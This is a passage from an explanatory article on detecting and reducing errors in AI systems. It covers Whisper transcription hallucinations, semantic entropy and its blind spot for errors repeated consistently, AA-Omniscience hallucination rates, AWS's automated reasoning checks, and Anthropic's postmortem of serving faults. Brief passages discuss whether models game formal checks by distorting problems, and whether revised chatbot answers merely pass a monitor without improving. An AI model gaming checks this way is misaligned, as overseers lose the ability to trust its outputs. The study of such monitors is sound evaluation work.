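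The decoder's internal values are more informative. A detector that uses them over the whole transcript reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the test clips. It caught 66.7% of the hallucinations, and 58.1% of its alarms were real, which implies that it flagged about 9% of the correct transcripts. If hallucinations occurred at the 1.4% rate reported in *Careless Whisper*, only about one alarm in ten would be real, although easier audio would probably cause fewer false alarms. Adding text measures raised the AUROC to 0.90, but some of them require a correct transcript, which a deployed monitor does not have.

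Another approach is to search transcripts for phrases that Whisper often invents, as *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) proposed. This search is more useful when no one is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) compiled 40,891 phrases and found that 53.6% of Whisper large-v3's outputs on audio without speech matched one exactly. On the earnings calls, where people do say "thank you", a phrase search had an AUROC of only 0.54 in the tests by Jasiński and colleagues.

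### Changing the model

Many operators cannot rely on the built-in checks at all. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, offers none of the three limits. Researchers have therefore tried to make Whisper itself less likely to invent text:

- *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports over 80% fewer inventions on audio without speech, with no loss of accuracy on speech.
- Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted internal values while the model was running. This cut the rate on such audio from 86.88% to 27.33% for Whisper large-v3.
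- *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes an adjustment that raises the no-speech probability on such audio, so the existing check rejects more inventions. The average rate fell from 31.31% to 2.44%. Applying the adjustment only when Whisper already suspected silence gave 3.74% and rejected less real speech.

These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the starting rates depend heavily on the test audio and on what counts as invented text. In Zolkepli's tests, with the retry switched off, Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of room-noise clips. The figure was 100% when any output counted, even a lone full stop.

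Training a model to output nothing when there is no speech can also make it miss speech. One version of Whisper that the company Mesolitica retrained, partly on audio without speech, produced words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and returned nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech.

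Zolkepli instead trained large-v3 both on audio without speech and on recordings of the phrases it tends to invent. The best version wrote words for one of the 42 room-noise clips (2.4%) and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. On 4,421 real recordings without speech, it still wrote words for 47.8%, down from 99.9%. The word error rate on clear English speech rose from 3.5% to 4.1%.

Later tests found invented text in other companies' models too, although Koenecke and colleagues had considered it a problem specific to OpenAI. On the hard clips in *HALAS*, Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet models invented text in 30 to 34% of cases, compared with 23.8% for Whisper large-v3. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports rates on noise-only audio of 25.2% for Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, 29.3% for Funasr-ASR and 4.5% for its own model. According to Real Python, OpenAI's hosted Whisper is now a legacy product alongside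 gpt-transcribe and gpt-live-transcribe. Users still download Whisper large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month, roughly eight times as often as its nearest open rival.

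## Semantic entropy: comparing several answers to the same question

Much of the text that Whisper invented changed between runs, so researchers found it by running the same audio twice. The same test works on chatbots. If a model answers a factual question ten times and the answers contradict each other, some must be wrong. But a chatbot rarely words an answer the same way twice, so the monitor has to compare meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a score that does this.

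The score is meant to detect confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary claims that can change with something as irrelevant as the random seed. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Confabulations are only some of the errors people call hallucinations. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, perhaps because it learned a common misconception, and Farquhar and colleagues did not design their method to catch such consistent errors.

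### From ten answers to one number

The model first answers the question at a temperature of 0.1, which gives something close to its most probable answer. This is the answer to be checked. The model then answers ten more times at a temperature of 1.

A second language model groups the ten answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The model also receives the question, because "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" only in reply to "What is the capital of France?" The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

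The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is a group's share of the answers, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose the question is when the Forth Bridge opened, and seven answers give 1890, two give 1889 and one gives 1882. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

| How ten answers split | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All agree | 0 |
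| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| All different | 2.30 |

An even split between two answers scores lower than the bridge example, even though its most common answer has 50% of the votes rather than 70%. Entropy rises when the leading answer's share falls, but also when there are more competing answers. The score applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so a monitor can flag a correct answer. If the threshold were 0.5 and the model's main answer were 1890, the year the bridge opened, the alarm would be false.

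*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, divides the entropy by its largest possible value, so every score lies between 0 and 1. With ten answers, the divisor is ln 10, and the bridge question scores 0.35.

The main version of semantic entropy weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, which requires access to those probabilities. A simpler version just counts answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting performs about as well, so a company can monitor a model it reaches only through another company's service, even if that service doesn't provide the probabilities.

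### The experiments of 2024

The original tests used six open models that are several generations old: LLaMA 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two, and Mistral Instruct. The researchers drew 400 test questions from each of five collections: trivia, Wikipedia articles, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary-school maths problems. Some collections supply a passage that contains the answer, but the researchers withheld these passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

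The study compared semantic entropy with three other methods. The first, plain entropy, uses the probabilities of the exact wordings. The second shows the model its own sampled answers and asks it whether the main one is true. The third is a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict errors from the model's final hidden values.

| Score | Average AUROC over 30 pairings of a model and a question set |
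|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | 0.687 |

For a rough idea of what the difference in AUROC means for an operator, suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. A monitor that flags 5% of the right answers catches about 31% of the wrong ones if its AUROC is 0.79, and about 17% if it is 0.69. Semantic entropy was clearly the best of the four, but it would still have missed most errors at that setting.

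Plain entropy does worse because it counts differently worded answers as different even when they mean the same thing. When asked which sector of construction includes refineries and power plants, LLaMA 2 generated three differently worded sentences that all gave the answer "industrial". Plain entropy flagged the answer, but semantic entropy did not. The trained classifier performed worse when the test questions came from a different collection than the training questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples.

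The figure of 0.790 covers all wrong answers, including those the model would repeat every time, so Farquhar and colleagues call it a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. That is a reasonable way to judge the method, but a chatbot operator needs to know about all wrong answers, and for that purpose 0.790 is the actual result rather than a lower bound.

As a fallback, the system can decline to answer, warn the user or search for a source. Declining raises accuracy on the questions it still answers.

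### Checking a biography claim by claim

A longer text contains many claims, and two versions of it may agree on some but not others. Rewriting each sentence several times does not help much. In a biography, for example, one version of a sentence may be about the person's family and the next about their career, so the entropy would reflect the model's choice of topic.

Farquhar and colleagues solved this by turning claims into questions. Suppose a biography says a chemist was born in Leeds. Software extracts the claim, and a language model writes questions that it could answer, such as "Where was she born?" The original model answers each question three times without being given the biography's claim as the expected answer. For each question, the monitor calculates the entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, then averages the results across all questions about that claim.

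Semantic entropy is a coarse measure with only four answers per question. It is 0.56 if three answers agree and one differs, and 1.39 if all four differ. Averaging over several questions partly makes up for this.

The test used 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little else about them online. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either of the two methods that ask the model about its claims. Asking the model worked slightly better when the monitor rejected more than the most suspicious 20% of claims. The sample is small, and claims about the same person are probably not independent, so these results are less firm than those for single questions.

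*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) checks each claim directly against 25 new responses to the same prompt, without writing questions. A smaller language model decides whether each response supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and the score is the entropy of these three groups. This method is simpler, but the entropy is 0 whether all 25 responses support the claim or all contradict it. Including the original claim among the answers, as in the biography test, keeps the score above 0 when all the new responses contradict it.

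### Correct answers that look different

Semantic entropy causes false alarms when the grouping is too fine. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital television service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Both are correct. But the monitor groups two answers together only if each implies the other, and the year does not imply the full date. It therefore put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as a confabulation.

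A looser rule would merge these answers, but it could also merge answers whose differences matter. The year is usually enough for a launch date, but a patient asking when to take a tablet needs more than the day. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that grouping answers requires judgement about the context. They present the BSkyB case as an example and do not report how often such false alarms occur.

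Semantic entropy is harder to interpret when a question has many correct answers. If someone asks for the name of a French river, ten replies could name ten real rivers and score 2.30, the maximum. All the question sets in the 2024 tests came with reference answers, so the results are little evidence of how well the method handles requests for suggestions, opinions or stories.

### The same false answer every time

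If all ten replies wrongly say the Forth Bridge opened in 1889, the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, and the monitor accepts the false answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors of this kind in open models.

They took each model's most probable answer to a question and drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a "self-consistent error" if all 15 samples matched its meaning. Under this strict definition, an error that appeared in only 14 of the 15 samples would count as inconsistent, although the entropy of those samples would be just 0.24.

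Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors well, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across four models and two question sets. On self-consistent errors, AUROCs ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, mostly worse than chance, because a repeated false answer has an entropy at or near zero. A correct answer cannot score lower than that, and it scores higher whenever its samples vary, so the monitor tends to rank correct answers as more likely to be false.

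Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Suppose a small model gets 20% of questions wrong inconsistently and 5% consistently, and a large model gets 5% wrong in each way. The large model is much more accurate, but semantic entropy misses half of its errors, compared with a fifth of the small model's.

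It is uncertain whether this trend continues in today's leading models, which are much larger and trained differently. The cause of self-consistent errors is also unclear. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they did not test either explanation.

### Reading the model's internal values

Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation. Even if all ten samples agree, the system has to produce eleven answers and check 18 times whether one answer implies another (nine comparisons, each in both directions). *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation by using Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy.

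*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) replaces repeated sampling with a probe, a small classifier that reads the values in a model's hidden layers. To train one, researchers first calculate the semantic entropy of many questions by repeated sampling, then look for a weighted sum of hidden values that predicts it. The trained probe can estimate the entropy from a single pass through the model, as *SEReDeEP* (2025) explains. The original paper found that hidden values carry this information across a variety of models, tasks and layers.

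A probe of this kind should miss the same errors as the score it is trained to predict. If the model gives the same false answer every time, the semantic entropy in the training data is 0, and the probe learns to treat such cases as safe.

Researchers can instead train a probe on whether answers were right or wrong. Such a probe can also learn to recognise false answers that a model gives consistently, but someone has to supply the correct answers for training. Tan and colleagues compared such a probe with other detectors, and the table gives the range of AUROCs across their four models and two question sets. Both probes in the table were trained on one question set and tested on the other.

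| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The probe did about as well as semantic entropy on inconsistent errors and much better on self-consistent ones. This appears to contradict the 2024 experiments, where a trained classifier came last. A difference in method may partly explain this: the earlier classifier was a simple regression on the final hidden values, while Tan's team trained a small neural network and chose the layer that worked best.

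The second model helps because different models tend to repeat different falsehoods. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The improved detector feeds the first model's answer into the second model, applies another probe to the second model's hidden values, and combines the two probes' scores.

This advantage depends on the second model. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 made on one set of science questions. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. When the second model was the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the best combination used none of the first model's hidden values.

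That last result is encouraging for anyone monitoring a commercial model without access to its hidden values, because the second model needs only the question and the answer. But a designer who can run a model ten times larger could use it to answer the questions instead. The developer of a leading model has no larger model to use, and the gain from the small helper model was modest.

The claim-by-claim method starts only once a long text is complete, and by then a user may already have read it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) aims to identify invented entities, such as names, while the model is still writing. A system with such a detector could stop at the first invented name, or look it up, before the model writes more sentences that depend on it.

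### How often current models give false answers

Current models still give many false answers to hard factual questions, even when told to decline if unsure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this for the company Artificial Analysis. Models answer short factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, without being able to search for information.

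Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, a reply of "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

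Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 5 partially right and 10 wrong, and declines 25. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, although only 10% of its replies are false.

The instruction to decline makes the model its own monitor, and the hallucination rate is roughly that monitor's miss rate. The rate does not count false alarms, which here are questions the model declined but could have answered correctly, so a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0.

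The current version of the test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

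These rates do not show how often each model is wrong, because each rate covers only the questions that model failed to answer correctly, and those questions differ between models. The next table adds the share of all questions that each model answered incorrectly. It also includes Claude Fable 5.2, which leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranking. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores.

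| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | False answers to all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer false answers, because it answers more questions correctly and has fewer left to get wrong. A low rate also doesn't mean that a model can answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate in the ranking, at 8%.

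The best model depends on how harmful a false answer would be. Artificial Analysis subtracts the percentage of false answers from the percentage of correct ones, which gives Fable 67 points and Carbon 54. If each false answer counted five times as much, Argon would have about 38 points, Carbon 35 and Fable 19.

Scores have risen a lot since the first version of the test in November 2025. The best model then, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% at its high setting. Hallucination rates can't be compared directly between versions, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that were public or had become too easy, and added new ones. This change lowered most models' scores, which makes the rise in the top score more impressive.

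Artificial Analysis describes the hallucination rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted ignorance. Some of these answers may be guesses that would change on a second attempt, and others may be errors the model would repeat every time. Semantic entropy could catch only the first kind. Artificial Analysis's test asks each question once, so it cannot separate the two. Jackson and colleagues justify the single run by showing that overall scores hardly changed over ten repetitions for a sample of models, but scores could stay stable even if the wrong answers differed each time.

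## Automated reasoning checks: testing a chatbot's answer against written rules

A check that only compares a chatbot's answers with each other will miss a false answer that the chatbot gives ten times in a row. If the question is about a company's own rules, a monitor can instead compare the answer with those rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a monitor that does this with formal logic. A simpler and much more common check tests only whether the output has the right form.

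### Fixed formats

Suppose an online shop's chatbot sends its refund decisions to the payment software. The shop can require each decision to follow a schema, a fixed set of fields with permitted types and ranges.

| Field | Permitted values | Chatbot's output |
|---|---|---|
| Refund due | True or false | True |
| Days since purchase | Whole number from 0 to 365 | 12 |
| Amount | £0 to £500 | £80 |

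The customer wrote on 26 April that she had bought an £80 lamp on 12 March. That was 45 days earlier, and the shop gives refunds only within 30 days. The chatbot mistook the date for the number of days since the purchase. Its output met every limit, so the payment software sent her £80.

Model providers can enforce much of a schema while the model writes, by blocking any token that would break the format. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, this guarantees the type of each field and the presence of required fields, except when the model refuses a request or runs out of space. It does not cover minimum and maximum values, which some of Anthropic's helper software checks after the model has finished. AWS's format enforcement also omits numerical limits, so developers using it need a separate range check.

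*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often well-formed output is wrong. It gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right, and 46.9% of its outputs had no errors. The scoring was strict, since "United States" counted as wrong where the reference answer was "American". Even so, a schema check would have passed nearly all of these errors.

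### Three refund rules and four verdicts

AWS released its Automated Reasoning checks to all customers in August 2025. A customer uploads a policy document, and a language model turns it into variables and if-then rules. The shop's policy might become:

1. If the purchase was at most 30 days ago and the customer has a receipt, a refund is due.
2. If the purchase was more than 30 days ago, no refund is due.
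3. If the item is faulty, a refund is due.

The software stores the rules in a formal language in which rule 2 reads `(=> (> daysSincePurchase 30) (not refundDue))`. When the chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the facts in the conversation into premises and the chatbot's claim into a conclusion. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then checks the claim against the rules.

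The solver checks whether the conclusion can be true, and whether it can be false, given the rules and the premises. Suppose the chatbot tells four customers, "Yes, you can have a refund."

| What the customer wrote | Can a refund be due? | Can it not be due? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought 12 days ago, has the receipt | Yes | No | Valid |
| Bought 45 days ago | No | Yes | Invalid |
| Bought 12 days ago | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |
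| Bought 40 days ago, faulty | No | No | Impossible |

"Satisfiable" means the rules leave the answer open. In the third case, the solver returns one scenario with a refund and one without, and comparing them shows that the receipt matters. The chatbot can then ask about the receipt.

The fourth case reveals a fault in the policy. Rule 2 forbids a refund and rule 3 requires one, so no situation can satisfy both. The shop probably meant rule 3 as an exception but didn't say so. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues at Amazon, describes the same problem in an airline's refund policy. One sentence ruled out refunds for anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, while a later section allowed them for passengers denied boarding. The software had turned both into rules without exceptions.

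The solver is most useful when several conditions interact. In another example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says that she can't afford it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted this answer. The usual price for a senior is $35.75 including tax, but the park also sells credit at 60 cents per dollar. The solver found that $15 of credit would lower the total to $35.34, even though using credit reduces the senior discount, so the correct verdict was Satisfiable.

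The checks only report a verdict, so the customer's developers have to write the code that acts on it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* advises them to send Valid answers to the user and to block or rewrite Invalid ones. For Satisfiable answers, they can ask the user for the missing facts or add a caveat. The monitor can't start until the answer is complete, and An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds.

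### Comparing translations

The solver's step is mathematically sound, but the translation before it relies on language models and can go wrong. AWS therefore has several models translate the same text independently, and the solver tests whether the translations mean the same thing. For whole days, "at most 30" and "fewer than 31" are equivalent, so translations that differ only in this way still agree. This resembles how semantic entropy groups answers, except that a solver compares formulas instead of a language model comparing sentences.

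Suppose a customer with a receipt says she bought her lamp "a month ago". Two models translate this as 30 days and the third as 31. She is owed a refund under the first reading but not the second. Each reading gets a confidence score equal to the share of models that produced it, here 2/3 and 1/3. By default all three models must agree, so the software returns the verdict "translation ambiguous" along with the competing readings. A developer can lower this threshold to get more definite verdicts, at the risk of more mistaken ones.

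If all three models output 30 days, the confidence is 1.0 and the verdict is Valid, even if she bought the lamp 31 days ago. This common-cause failure is plausible because language models are trained on much of the same text.

### The test on government policies

An and colleagues tested the system on questions about 59 documents from the UK government's website. Their paper is a later version of a preprint that Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title. The test had 377 valid answers and 186 that the monitor should not approve. The researchers made most of the bad answers mechanically, for instance by removing a necessary condition or swapping yes and no. They ran each of the 563 cases three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The rules were generated automatically, and nobody corrected them before the test.

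The monitor approved 179 answers, of which 169 (94.4%) were valid. But it failed to approve 962 of the 1,131 valid answers. If every verdict other than Valid counts as an alarm, the false-alarm rate is 85.1% and the miss rate is 1.8%.

The next table compares three versions of the monitor with a panel of three language-model judges, which approved an answer only if all three judges did.

| Method | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Bad answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were valid |
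|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 191 | 14 | 93.2% |
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Panel of judges | 366 | 30 | 92.4% |

Requiring all three translations to agree prevented 17 bad approvals compared with a single translation, but it blocked 148 good ones. The panel of judges approved more than twice as many valid answers as the strictest version, with a slightly larger share of mistakes. If the panel had withheld 54% of its approvals at random, it would have approved about 169 valid answers and 14 bad ones. The formal method approved 10 bad answers, but with so few errors the difference could be due to chance. Its clearer advantage is that it identifies the rules behind each verdict, so the company can inspect them.

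An and colleagues reply that an unapproved answer is not a failure, because the chatbot can revise it or pass the customer to a person. They tested revision on policies from six businesses, where three rounds of feedback raised the share of answers judged Valid from 9% to 46%. On the government questions, ten rounds raised it only from 10.5% to 23.6%.

The same monitor gave the feedback and judged the revised answers, so some of the gain could come from answers that pass its checks without being better. This effect seems limited, because even after all the revisions the monitor approved an answer to only one of the 14 government questions that the documents could not answer. When the researchers repeated the experiment with four other checkers, each giving its own feedback, those checkers approved answers to between 9 and 14 of these questions.

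### What "up to 99%" covers

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses", most recently in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). It made nearly the same claim in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). AWS names no test in either announcement. In the researchers' test, the monitor recognised 14.9% of correct answers, far below the 99% that a reader could easily infer from AWS's phrase. Its overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%, compared with 67% for simply approving every answer.

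The figure in the study that comes closest to the advertised one is what An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (bad answers approved / all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

The score's denominator includes every answer the monitor did not approve, so approving fewer answers raises the score. A monitor that approved nothing would score 100%. One that approved 179 answers at random would approve about 59 bad ones and still score 96.5%. The panel of judges scored 98.2%, below the researchers' target of 99%, but withholding 54% of its approvals at random would have raised its score to 99.2%.

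An and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can score well on soundness by abstaining, and they also report the share of valid answers approved. They chose soundness because companies with thousands of chats a day want to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval, but that likelihood also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 95% of them correct, and the monitor performs as it did in the test. It would approve about 1,420 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. It would hold back the other 8,571, about 94% of them correct.

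A bank may accept the extra work to keep wrong approvals to 9 in 10,000 answers, but a shop that has to pay people to read 8,571 held-back answers about lamps would probably switch the monitor off.

### Missing rules and unchecked claims

A Valid verdict covers only the parts of the conversation that the policy's variables can express. In *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the verdict may be Valid.

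The same gap affects the chatbot's own claims. Suppose it correctly tells a customer that a refund is due and adds that the money will arrive within an hour. The shop's three rules don't mention payment times, so the solver checks only the first claim and returns "Valid". A developer has to look beyond that result to see that the software lists the second claim as untranslated, which AWS tells developers to treat as a warning sign.

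The rules can also be wrong or out of date. If the shop shortens its refund limit to 14 days and nobody updates the rules, the solver will keep proving that customers are entitled to refunds after 20 days, because that conclusion follows correctly from the old limit.

Some policies are too ambiguous to translate. Under the airline's document, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it was unclear whether this applied to people who took the flight anyway. Someone at the airline has to decide that before a solver can check answers about it.

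### Checking the rules and the translation

Amazon's main remedy is human review. An and colleagues had a person spend several hours correcting the rules for the airline's policy, then compared the results on 62 test statements, 44 of them valid.

| | Valid statements approved (of 44) | Bad statements approved (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 11 | 2 |
| After review | 20 | 0 |

The improvement is large, but more than half of the valid statements still failed to get approval. About two thirds of the test statements were also available during the review, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. The test included only 18 bad statements, and a monitor that misses 15% of bad statements on average would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 18.

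AWS has tools that make the review easier. A "fidelity report" links each rule to the sentences it came from and scores how much of the document the rules cover. The software can also generate test scenarios from the rules, and since November 2025 it can write test questions and answers in ordinary language, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). Scenarios generated from the rules are good for finding rules that contradict each other or have absurd consequences. They are less likely to reveal a rule the software never extracted, which is why the links to the original document matter.

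To reduce translation errors, AWS recommends describing each variable in detail. For example, the description of a variable for months of employment should include an instruction to convert "2 years" to 24. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, proposes another check, which translates the formula back into English, translates that English into logic again, and uses a solver to compare the two formulas. If they disagree, at least one of the translations was wrong. If they agree, that is evidence but not proof that the original translation is right, since a misreading could survive the round trip.

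Research on similar systems confirms that translation is a weak point. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a checker that wrongly approved 23 outputs because its language model, GPT-4.1, altered the text when passing it on for checking. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested whether models distort a problem to make it easier to prove. It found no systematic distortion when a model wrote the translation and the proof together. Separating the two steps, as AWS does, changed where translation errors occurred but did not remove them, and the available detection methods missed some kinds of error.

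Independent tests of Amazon's product are scarce. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) discusses it, but relies on the researchers' own benchmarks and describes the same drawbacks, namely that valid answers are held for review and complex policies take work to vet. The consultancy tecRacer ran its own test in *The cure?* (2025), using the rules of an invented company that insures homes against mythical creatures and covers at most 50 zombies per incident. When a chatbot answered that 51 zombies were not covered, the product rated the answer Valid in one run and "translation ambiguous" in another, though the only change was that the question said "held" instead of "hold".

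Another of tecRacer's results seems to come from a gap in the rules. The insurer covers at most four vampires per household and does not allow vampires and zombies in the same area. A chatbot answered that the basic policy covered a customer with five vampires and ten zombies in one place. The verdict should have been Invalid, but it was Satisfiable. One likely reason is that the extracted rule prohibited the creatures from living together but did not link this to whether the insurance pays. The monitor did not approve the answer, but under AWS's advice a developer could still have sent it to the customer with a caveat.

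## Corrupted output from Claude and ChatGPT: faults in the serving software

The checks described so far mostly look for errors that a model makes by itself. A chatbot can also give bad answers because of a fault in the serving software, which sends each request to a server, runs the model and turns its probabilities into text. In August and September 2025, three such faults affected Anthropic's Claude models at the same time. Many of the bad answers were hard to tell from a chatbot's ordinary mistakes, so Anthropic took a month to fix the first fault.

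Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the dates:

| Fault | Began | Noticed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Complaints from early August, investigation from late August | 4 September |
| Foreign characters and broken code | 25 August | By 2 September | 2 September |
| Most probable token dropped | 25 or 26 August | By 4 September in Haiku 3.5, later in Opus 3 | 4 September in Haiku 3.5, 12 September in Opus 3 |

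Anthropic gives two dates for the start of the dropped-token fault. In its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), it dates the end of the fault to 5 September instead of 4 September.

### Requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic was preparing servers to give Sonnet 4 a context window of a million tokens, which would let it take in far more text at once. From 5 August, some short requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent more short requests there, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

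About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. If 0.8% of requests had been misrouted at random, a user who sent 100 would have had a 55% chance of at least one being misrouted. With perfectly sticky routing, one user in 125 would have had all 100 misrouted and the others none. The stickiness helps explain why the complaints contradicted each other.

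A simple rule could have caught this fault without judging any answers:

*Raise an alarm if a short request arrives at a server meant for long ones.*

A check for misrouted requests would have raised an alarm on the first day, but only if someone had anticipated the mistake. Anthropic chose the more general remedy of running its quality tests continuously on the servers that answer real users. The test questions have to take the same route as users' requests, because a test on a correctly configured server cannot reveal a routing error. Even then, only about 8 of 1,000 test questions would have reached the wrong servers in early August.

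### Thai letters in an English answer

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software then occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

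Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a test is a range check on the characters in a reply. A simple version would flag any reply containing letters from a script that does not appear in the prompt, but it would also flag a correct reply to someone who asks in English how to say hello in Thai.

These false alarms are less of a problem when the monitor counts flagged replies over many requests. Suppose one English prompt in 10,000 normally gets a reply with Thai letters, and a fault raises the rate to three in 10,000. In 100,000 prompts, the count rises from about 10 to about 30, more than six standard deviations above normal. Software can do the counting without anyone reading the conversations. But counting characters doesn't detect the fault when the stray token is an English word. Broken code also needs a different check, such as a program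 that tests the syntax.

### When the most probable token disappears

To write a reply, Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token. The software keeps the most probable tokens, until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 99%, and picks one of these at random. Finding the most probable tokens means sorting numbers spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a fast approximate method that was supposed to be inaccurate only for the least probable tokens. A fault in the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the TPUs, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token.

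Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the next token is "Paris" with a probability of 95%, "a" with 3% and "Lyon" with 1%. If "Paris" disappears, the other probabilities grow twentyfold so that they total 100%, and the model writes "Lyon" about one time in five. The sentence is fluent, so it would pass simple limits on the text, as Whisper's invented sentences do.

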